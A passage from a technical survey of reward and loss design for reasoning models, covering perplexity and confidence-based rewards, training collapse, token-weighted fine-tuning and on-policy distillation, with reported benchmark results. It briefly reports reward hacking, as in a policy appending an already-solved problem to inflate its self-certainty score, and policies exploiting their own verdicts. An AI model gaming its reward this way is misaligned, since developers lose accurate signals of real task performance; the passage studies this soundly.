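If the average log probability per token is −1, 100 tokens of reasoning give a perplexity of 1.20 and 1,000 tokens give 1.13. Longer reasoning therefore scores better when the reference answer is equally probable, which works against the collapse. A response also earns a separate bonus for each competing response that is both longer and worse.

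The main reward depends only on a response's rank within its group. With four responses, the rewards are either 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, or 1 for the best and 0 for the rest. Miscalibration that leaves the order unchanged doesn't affect these rewards, but a difference of 0.001 in perplexity counts as much as a difference of 1. The probabilities come from a slowly updated copy of the policy, which keeps the scoring stable while the policy changes.

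### Right answers in other words

All these rewards give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5" and, after some reasoning, the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.5 and "1.6" with probability 0.4. The policy would be right 90% of the time, but VeriFree's reward is 0.5. Other reasoning that leads to "8/5" with probability 0.6 and to a wrong answer otherwise gets a reward of 0.6, although it leads to a right answer less often.

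The correct reward would be the total probability of all equivalent answers, $\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \pi(a \mid x, z)$. Tang and colleagues point out that computing it would require listing every member of $\mathcal{A}$, which is rarely possible. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version on MATH, using extra correct forms of each answer collected from a trained model, and accuracy improved only slightly. However, short mathematical answers have few common forms, and training pushes the policy towards the form in the dataset. Rewarding only one form could do more harm when answers are in ordinary prose.

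A checker is the better choice where it works well. Tang and colleagues combined a checker with JEPO on a mathematics dataset in which the checker could not verify at least 40% of the answers. They used the ordinary 0/1 reward when at least one response in a group passed the checker, and JEPO when none did. The combination did about as well as RLVR when scored by the checker alone, and better when the scoring also used a judge to find correct answers that the checker had missed.

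### Finer credit within answers and reasoning

The mean token probability also has a weakness, because easy tokens can keep it high when the important token is improbable. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine easy tokens, at 0.95 each, and one that carries the content. If good reasoning raises that token's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the product rises from 0.03 to 0.60, but the mean rises only from 0.86 to 0.95. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, argue that a policy can therefore earn a high mean with trivial reasoning. In their experiments with Llama models, reasoning trained with RLPR's reward quickly became short and repetitive.

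They propose a weighted sum of the token probabilities, $\sum_t w_t c_t$. The version that did best overall on the two Llama models they trained sets $w_t$ in proportion to $-\log c_t^{\text{base}}$, where $c_t^{\text{base}}$ is the token's probability without any reasoning. If the weights sum to 1, the decisive token in the example gets 87% of the weight, and the reward rises from 0.17 to 0.95. With Llama-3.1-8B, this version scored 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 65.0% for RLPR's reward and 29.0% for SFT.

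The weights make calibration matter again. If a calibrated model would give a token a probability of 0.60 without reasoning but an overconfident model gives it 0.95, the token's weight before rescaling is 0.05 instead of 0.51, so the method largely ignores a token on which reasoning could have helped.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, assign credit within the reasoning instead. They use the log reward for the response as a whole, and then compare two probabilities for each reasoning token $z_t$:

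$$\log \pi(z_t \mid x^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $x^+$ is the question with the reference answer added to the prompt. A token that becomes more probable when the answer is added gets a larger advantage, and one that becomes less probable gets a smaller one. The method standardises these differences within each response, clips the extremes, and limits the adjustment so that it never changes the advantage's sign. Without such limits, the adjustments could make training unstable.

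Accuracy averaged over seven mathematics and science benchmarks was 31.5% with a 0/1 reward, 31.5% with the log reward alone and 34.0% with the token-level adjustment. More than half of the 2.5-point gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. On four general benchmarks, the averages were 34.6%, 36.4% and 37.0% respectively, so most of the improvement there came from the log reward.

Piao and Park compare probabilities from two different models, the current policy and the frozen reference. If training has made the policy more confident overall, its most probable tokens score higher even when conditioning on the answer doesn't change their probabilities. Using the current policy for both terms would remove this effect but require another pass over the reasoning.

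## Rewarding confidence when no answer is known

Several methods from 2025 need no reference answer, checker or judge because their only reward comes from the probabilities that the policy computes as it writes. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the most confident ones more probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such confidence measures are not probabilities of being correct unless something else calibrates them. The reward is useful only where more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

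### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure is the log probability of the whole answer, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Many implementations divide it by the number of tokens, $n$. It depends only on the tokens that the policy wrote. The other two measures use the whole distribution $p_t$ over the vocabulary $V$ at each step. Negative entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it falls as the probability spreads out:

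$$R_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ and $p_t$:

$$R_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so it depends mostly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens have 0.4998 each and the other two 0.0002 each, the entropy is 0.70 and the self-certainty is 3.22. The first distribution is more confident by entropy, but the second is more confident by self-certainty even though the model is undecided between two tokens.

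### The gains reported in 2025

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which is GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared self-certainty with two other rewards, the usual reward for a right answer and a majority-vote reward for matching the most common answer in the group. They also tested the trained models on LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, which cover programming, a subject that was not in the training data.

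| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Right answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came close to the right-answer reward on mathematics and beat it on programming. But the gain in mathematics came within the first ten updates, when the Intuitor policy scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly more than at the end of training. The policy trained with the right-answer reward scored lower at that point but overtook it later.

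Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the reward. They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families on five benchmarks, and compared their method, RENT, with a reward only for putting the answer in the right format. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons, but on every benchmark except GSM8K they trained on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT beat the format reward by more than one point only with the Mistral model.

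Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards raised its average over the five benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.8%, while RENT raised it from 50.2% to 57.7%. About a third of RENT's gain therefore did not depend on information about confidence.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in language model post-training. They reported that, with their method, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a programming benchmark. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) notes that this version of the method changes no parameters, so the result is not evidence about training.

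### Why the policy sharpens

Suppose the reward is the reference model's own log probability of the answer, $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The power is greater than 1, so probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones. Researchers call this sharpening. It has the same effect as applying a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$ to whole answers.

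| Answer | Reference model | Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Training at $\beta = 0.25$ raises the policy's accuracy on this question from 60% to 97% if A is right, but lowers it from 30% to 3% if B is right. In the second case, the error is hard to undo because the policy rarely writes B, so later training has almost no right answers to reinforce. This training never changes the order of the answers by probability, so a developer who already picked the most probable answer would gain nothing.

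Now suppose there are many such questions and the reference model is calibrated, so that A is right on 60% of them, B on 30% and C on 10%. Sampling from the reference model gives an accuracy of $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46\%$. At $\beta = 0.25$, accuracy rises to 59%, close to the maximum of 60% from always answering A. But the policy now gives A a probability of 0.97, even though A is still right only 60% of the time. The policy becomes more accurate but loses its calibration, much as it does in RLVR with a checker.

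Overconfidence in the reference model makes training concentrate on an answer faster, but doesn't change which answer it favors. If the model's distribution is a calibrated one raised to the power $k$, the optimum is the calibrated distribution raised to the power $k(1 + 1/\beta)$. The harm comes from questions where the most likely answer is wrong.

In practice the reward usually comes from the current policy, so it grows as the policy sharpens. With $r = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the objective becomes

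$$(1-\beta)\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For any $\beta$ below 1, both sums are highest when the policy puts all its probability on the reference model's most likely answer. With a frozen reward and $\beta = 1$, the penalty would have kept the probability of that answer at 0.78, but now it allows the policy to become completely certain.

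### How training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to most rewards of this kind, expressing each as a cross-entropy between the policy's distribution and an anchor distribution. For self-certainty, the anchor is the uniform distribution, and the reward grows as the policy moves away from it. For negative entropy, the anchor is the policy's own distribution, and for log probability, it is the token the policy wrote. For these two rewards, the reward grows as the cross-entropy falls.

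They prove that a majority vote drives the probability of the initial majority answer to 1, if that answer stays the most common and every update makes some progress. To check this, they trained on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per update. The most common answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 updates. They only sketch a proof for log probability and entropy, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty because a more probable answer does not always have a higher self-certainty.

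They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with the average log probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right and only increased the policy's confidence in it. Two greedy answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The greedy answer can change because it does not always have the highest reward.

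The main experiments used the same model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. When the majority vote was the reward, accuracy on AIME and AMC problems at first matched or exceeded that from training on true answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem for five rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse of majority-vote training by only about 40 updates.

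The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short | Each extra token lowers the product |
| Negative entropy and average log probability | Answers became repetitive | Repeated text is easy to predict, which raises the average |
| Self-certainty and majority vote | Accuracy fell slowly | The policy sharpened less aggressively |

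He and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but in several of their settings, training on self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved accuracy much. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether raising mean self-certainty gives lasting gains. It replaces the mean with a vote that compares answers at several ranked levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier methods.

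Scoring with a frozen copy of the original model does not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty this way, the policy began, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer. This raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in their runs, and they concluded that it prevents reward hacking. However, performance still declined when He and colleagues scored with the current policy.

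### What predicts collapse

He and colleagues trained with the majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. With three random seeds per size, none of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, while all of the runs on 512 did. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well.

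In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Nearly all the rewards then went to wrong answers, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. The model cannot have learned those gains from the rewarded answers. They attribute the gains to sharpening on one problem carrying over to others, where the most likely answer may be right. Better formatting could also explain some of the improvement.

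Collapse also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by update 200, while a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accurate throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40, and its supervised fine-tuned version lasted longer. In both families, the pretrained model started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned version.

He and colleagues turn this into a test for choosing a model. The Model Collapse Step is the first update at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that true answers would give. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for running RLVR on all seven. A developer would need true answers to run the test as defined, although He and colleagues say it needs none. Seven models are also too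 few to show how reliable the test is.

### Collapse as a problem shared between questions

Sharpening explains why a policy gets stuck on a wrong answer to one question, but not why adding more questions should make training collapse, or why a policy sometimes ends up giving the same answer to everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both the collapse and the repeated answer to the parameters that the questions share.

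Ding's model has $N$ questions with two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit of plus on question $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that question, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain format or a certain number. With a majority vote over three samples, the average change in the logit is

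$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \bar F, \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1), \quad p = \sigma(z)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar F$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. The first term raises the probability of the answer that is already most probable for each question. The second term shifts the model's probabilities on all questions in the same direction.

If plus is more likely on half the questions and minus on the other half, their contributions to $\bar F$ cancel. Suppose sampling noise then shifts every logit slightly towards plus. The model becomes more certain on the questions where plus was already more likely, and less certain on the others. While $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79, $F$ grows with certainty, so the plus questions contribute more to $\bar F$ than the minus questions and the shift grows. Outside that range, $F$ shrinks with certainty,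 so the shift shrinks too.

The result depends on whether the questions leave this range before the shift is large enough to flip the minority. Each question receives $1/N$ of the updates, so with more questions each one takes longer to become certain. The shared parameter learns from all of them and does not slow down. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

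Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial shift, $a$ is the initial distance of the logits from zero, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial probability of 0.62 for the favoured answer, the critical number was about 536. Doubling $\lambda$ reduced it by a factor of between four and five. Models that started with probabilities above 0.79 never collapsed.

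Ding then tested the mechanism on a small Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. This cancels any change that moves all outputs equally, and none of the 168 runs collapsed. When Ding then added a strong enough output bias common to all inputs, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The ordinary network collapsed more often with more training questions and at higher sampling temperatures.

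These interventions are good evidence that a shared direction causes collapse in this network. Predicting collapse was much harder. A simulation based on measurements of the untrained network ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its yes-or-no predictions were right 71% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse.

Ding also tried to fix the problem with a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across questions. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed to a single answer. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs did, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network confidently gave a mix of plus and minus answers, following a rule unrelated to the task. A developer who checks only for identical answers would miss this failure.

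Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and all the experiments used majority votes instead of token probabilities. Developers therefore cannot use the critical number in the formula to decide how many problems are safe to use. The threshold that He and colleagues found, between 128 and 512, comes from one model and one dataset.

### Where the reward is useful

These rewards are most useful for a small set of questions in a field where the model's most common answer is usually right and labels are expensive. Before training, a developer can estimate the possible gain by sampling 32 answers to each of a few hundred labelled questions and comparing the average accuracy with the accuracy of the most common answer. If the average is 46% and the most common answer is right 60% of the time, sharpening could gain up to about 14 points on similar questions, but if the most common answer is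 right only 47% of the time, there is little to gain.

Taking a majority vote over 32 answers each time someone uses the model would give the same improvement without training. Training is worthwhile when generating that many answers is impractical, because the trained model gets most of the benefit from a single answer.

The reward keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. That decision requires a held-out set with true answers, so "no labels" means only no labels for the training questions. The ten-update results from Intuitor suggest checking accuracy from the start. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence can make RENT fail catastrophically, and they advise against using such a method in the real world without safeguards.

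Which tokens count towards the reward also matters. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence near the end of a response correlated with accuracy much better than confidence near the beginning. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone correlated poorly. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes those tokens, as with a judge's verdict.

For tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, the policy's own verdict on its answer may be a better reward than its confidence. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct. Training on these verdicts gave much higher accuracy than training on average log probability. The verdicts became less accurate around update 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered. The pretrained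 Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

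## Weighting individual tokens by the model's own or a teacher's probability

Ordinary SFT gives every token of an example answer the same weight. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead weight each token by its probability under either the policy itself or a teacher, a model whose behaviour the policy should copy. A miscalibrated probability can therefore change how much the policy learns from a token.

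### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes its own answers and gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the example answer $y^*$ exactly, and 0 for anything else. The average update is the same as in SFT if the software divides each reward by the answer's probability:

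$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

If the policy would write $y^*$ once in 100 attempts, that one attempt counts 100 times. Wu and colleagues blame this inverse weight for unstable training and for overfitting to unlikely examples. DFT cancels it by multiplying the loss by the probability. The probability of a whole answer is usually tiny, so DFT does this for each token separately. With $p_t$ for the policy's probability of the example's token $t$, the loss is

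$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The derivation does not prove that SFT is faulty. SFT never samples answers, so the inverse weight adds no sampling noise, and cancelling it changes what the policy learns. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, DFT follows the gradient of the sum of the token probabilities. This is the quantity that RLPR rewards, up to the division by length, and DFT corrects confident errors just as weakly. In SFT, an example token pulls its own logit upwards with strength $1-p$. In DFT, the strength is $p(1-p)$:

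| Probability of the example's token | Pull in SFT | Pull in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

If the policy gives a wrong token 0.99 and the right one 0.01, DFT corrects it a hundredth as strongly as SFT does. Milder overconfidence also weakens DFT's correction. Suppose a calibrated model would give the right token 0.20 and a wrong one 0.80. If the policy's log-odds are 2.5 times too large, it gives the right token only 0.03. SFT's pull toward the right token then rises from 0.80 to 0.97, while DFT's falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

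### Large gains in mathematics, losses on facts

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. Weighting whole answers instead of tokens gave almost no gain. The average was 15.8% when each answer was weighted by its full probability and 17.2% when it was weighted by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

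Part of DFT's gain probably comes from sharpening. The scores are averages over 16 answers sampled at temperature 1, which favours a more certain policy. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) tested DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also measured the share of problems that at least one of 16 samples solved. DFT's average accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 23.5% for SFT. But its 16 samples solved only 53.9% of the problems, compared with 55.5% for SFT and 64.1% for the model before fine-tuning.

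DFT failed when the training data contained facts that the model did not know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to unfamiliar names and dates because the model initially assigns them low probabilities. Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

### Anchoring the policy to its starting point

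Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a feedback loop in DFT. Tokens that are already likely get larger weights, which makes them likelier still, so training concentrates on less and less of the data and the policy drifts away from the starting model. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

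The ASFT penalty takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, so it averages over the starting model's tokens. Apart from a constant, it is the log loss with the starting model's probabilities as soft labels, so it tends to preserve that model's calibration, good or bad. It also limits how certain the trained model becomes. If a token is always the target and the starting model gives it a probability of 0.01, DFT alone pushes that probability towards 1, whereas in ASFT the DFT loss and the penalty balance at 0.95.

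Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training.

| Training examples | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| 100,000 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |

Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0% with 10,000 examples, so the gain came from the combination. In mathematics, where DFT already worked, the penalty made less difference. Averaging the five benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B, ASFT did between 0.1 points worse and 3.7 points better than DFT, depending on the amount of data. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 4.85 points, which does not match its scores.)

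The software company Writer used ASFT to train Palmyra x6, a tool-using model, from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. In the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (August 2026), Du, Kamble and colleagues compared SFT and ASFT in twelve development runs. They chose ASFT with a penalty strength of 0.1 and a low learning rate to keep the model close to its base. Palmyra x6 beat Writer's previous default model on all six benchmarks in the report, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

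Their penalty is cheaper to compute than Zhu and colleagues' because it uses only the probability of each training token. If the base model gives the token probability $b$ and the policy gives it $p$, the penalty is $b/p - 1 - \log(b/p)$. The combined pull on the token's logit is then

$$(1-p)\left[\,p - 0.1\left(1 - \frac{b}{p}\right)\right]$$

For $b = 0.01$ the pull reaches zero at $p = 0.011$, so training on that token alone hardly changes its probability. The same happens for any $b$ below 0.025, while more likely tokens can rise towards 1. Training on other tokens can still change an unlikely token's probability, because all tokens share the network's parameters. This loss is suitable for adding a skill from a small dataset without damaging the base model, but it corrects confident mistakes poorly.

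### Current or frozen weights

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove where DFT's feedback loop ends. Suppose that after a given piece of text, the training data continue with token $v$ in a share $p_{\text{data}}(v)$ of cases. If each round of training reaches the best distribution for the weights at the start of that round, then

$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_k(v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,p_{\text{data}}(v)^k$$

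As $k$ grows, all the probability moves to the most common token in the data, if the starting model gave that token nonzero probability. For example, if the data contain A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the starting model gives A a probability of 0.10, that probability rises to 0.86 after ten rounds and 0.997 after twenty.

Real training does not reach the optimum in every round, but DFT still leads to overconfidence for the same reason as RLVR, because its expected score is highest when the policy always picks the more common token. Where DFT converges depends on the data, whereas self-reward sharpens a policy towards its own most likely answer. However, DFT can take a very long time to correct a confident error.

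A developer can avoid the loop by computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the starting model. Hu and colleagues show that the target is then fixed and proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_0(v)$. With the same 60/40 data, the final probabilities of A are:

| Starting model's probability of A | SFT | Frozen weights | DFT, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (calibrated) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
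| 0.73 (overconfident) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.10 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1 |

Only SFT, whose loss is a proper scoring rule, reaches the right value in every row. Frozen weights cause less overconfidence than DFT, but they make an error in the starting model permanent.

Frozen weights have done well. Wang and colleagues' PriFT uses DFT's weights but computes them with the starting model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy from DFT's 35.9% to 39.7%, and the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 samples rose from 53.9% to 68.6%. On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, PriFT scored 35.8% and SFT scored 33.4%. PriFT needs one extra pass over the data, which adds about 17% more computation when training lasts two epochs.

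The weights must come from the unmodified starting model. Wang and colleagues tried fine-tuning the reference model with DFT, on as few as 2,000 examples, before freezing it and using it to supply the weights. The model trained with those weights did substantially worse. Weights from a larger math model did not help a smaller one.

A second version, PriFT-mass, keeps or drops each target token. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the target, including the target itself, and keeps the target if the sum is at least 0.5. It always keeps the most likely token, however flat the distribution, but overconfidence can still cause it to drop other tokens. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum for the second token is 0.5, so the method keeps it. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them reduces that sum to 0.28, so the method drops it.

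Wang and colleagues also continued training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. This added 19.5 points to the SFT model, which ended at 42.7%, but only 3.3 points to the DFT model, which ended at 39.6%. The PriFT-mass model reached 47.7%. A policy that already puts nearly all its probability on one line of reasoning rarely generates the alternatives that reinforcement learning could reward.

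Hu and colleagues' own method, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning, also uses a frozen copy but adds the correct final answer $c$ to its prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

$$p_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{p_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token with probability 0.2 that doubles the probability of the right answer gets a weight of 0.4. Hu and colleagues report better results than SFT and earlier token-weighting methods in their main tests on mathematics and programming. For programming, they replaced the answer with a short description of the algorithm, because the full solution would have revealed the tokens.

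### Two reasons for a low probability

A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain and the example is informative, or that the model assigns high probability to another good continuation and the example is noisy or just worded differently. Li, He and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) that SFT makes its strongest corrections in both cases. DFT makes only weak corrections in either case. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that probability alone hardly separates difficult reasoning steps from noise.

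Entropy could help distinguish positions where the model is uncertain, which have high entropy, from those where it assigns high probability to a different token, which have low entropy. The EAFT method gives more weight to tokens at high-entropy positions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EAFT scored 23.1%, slightly below SFT. Overconfidence also makes this distinction less reliable, because it lowers the entropy at positions where the model should be uncertain.

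*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses DFT's weight only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold and gives all other tokens full weight. It also trains on eight answers per question (one from the dataset, three from a larger model and four from the policy) and multiplies each update by a group-relative advantage. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 70.5% with GFT, 64.4% with DFT and 66.0% with GRPO. However, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct scored lower with GFT (44.8%) than with SFT (46.5%). Tokens below the threshold still have the same problem as in DFT.

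Li and colleagues prove that a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken a token's pull on its logit but can't reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT with LoRA and freezes the result. It then trains small gates that multiply the learned changes, token by token, by a number that can be negative or greater than 1. On three Qwen models, SCALE beat DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points in mathematics.

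The gates minimise entropy without using labels, so they have the same weakness as rewarding confidence. In Li and colleagues' two-answer example, lowering entropy strengthens helpful changes if the right answer is already more probable, and harmful changes if the wrong answer is.

### A teacher's probability as a reward for each token

Every method so far trains on text that someone else supplied. In on-policy distillation, the student (the policy in training) writes the answer and the teacher computes a probability for each token in it. The reward for token $t$ is the log-ratio

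$$\delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. A token with a probability of 0.1 under the student and 0.4 under the teacher gets a reward of 1.39. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2024) with the approach, which the developers of Qwen3 adopted for reasoning models. Its advantage is that the student gets feedback on the text that it actually writes, including text that follows its own mistakes.

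Because the student samples the tokens, the average of $\delta_t$ is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) uses this property to train with only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, instead of the whole vocabulary. The reward is highest on average when the two distributions are the same, so a student that learns perfectly also copies the teacher's miscalibration. (The temperature of the teacher's probabilities changes this target as well.)

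Overconfidence in the teacher also makes individual rewards more extreme. Suppose the student samples a valid but unusual token to which it assigned probability 0.2. The reward is −3.0 if a calibrated teacher gives the token 0.01, but −7.6 if an overconfident teacher gives it 0.0001. A low teacher probability therefore produces a very large penalty, whereas in DFT a low probability nearly removes the token from training.

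### A teacher that has seen the answer

The teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker. This method, called self-distillation, needs no larger model, but the student must learn to match probabilities that depend on information it will not have. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the consequences in three propositions, where $\mu(x)$ is the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly and $z$ is the extra information.

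Their first proposition is that if $z$ helps predict whether an answer is right, no function of the question $x$ alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The function of $x$ with the lowest mean squared error is $\mu(x)$. If the teacher's chance is 0.9 with half of the possible $z$ and 0.1 with the other half, the student's best estimate is 0.5, which still has a mean squared error of 0.16.

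The second concerns entropy. Extra information about the right reasoning lowers the average entropy of the teacher's distribution, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying it forces the student to become too certain. The first half is a theorem, but the second half depends on the case. For a fixed piece of text, the student distribution with the lowest average KL divergence to the teacher is

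$$\pi(v \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\log \pi_T(v \mid x, z)]\big)$$

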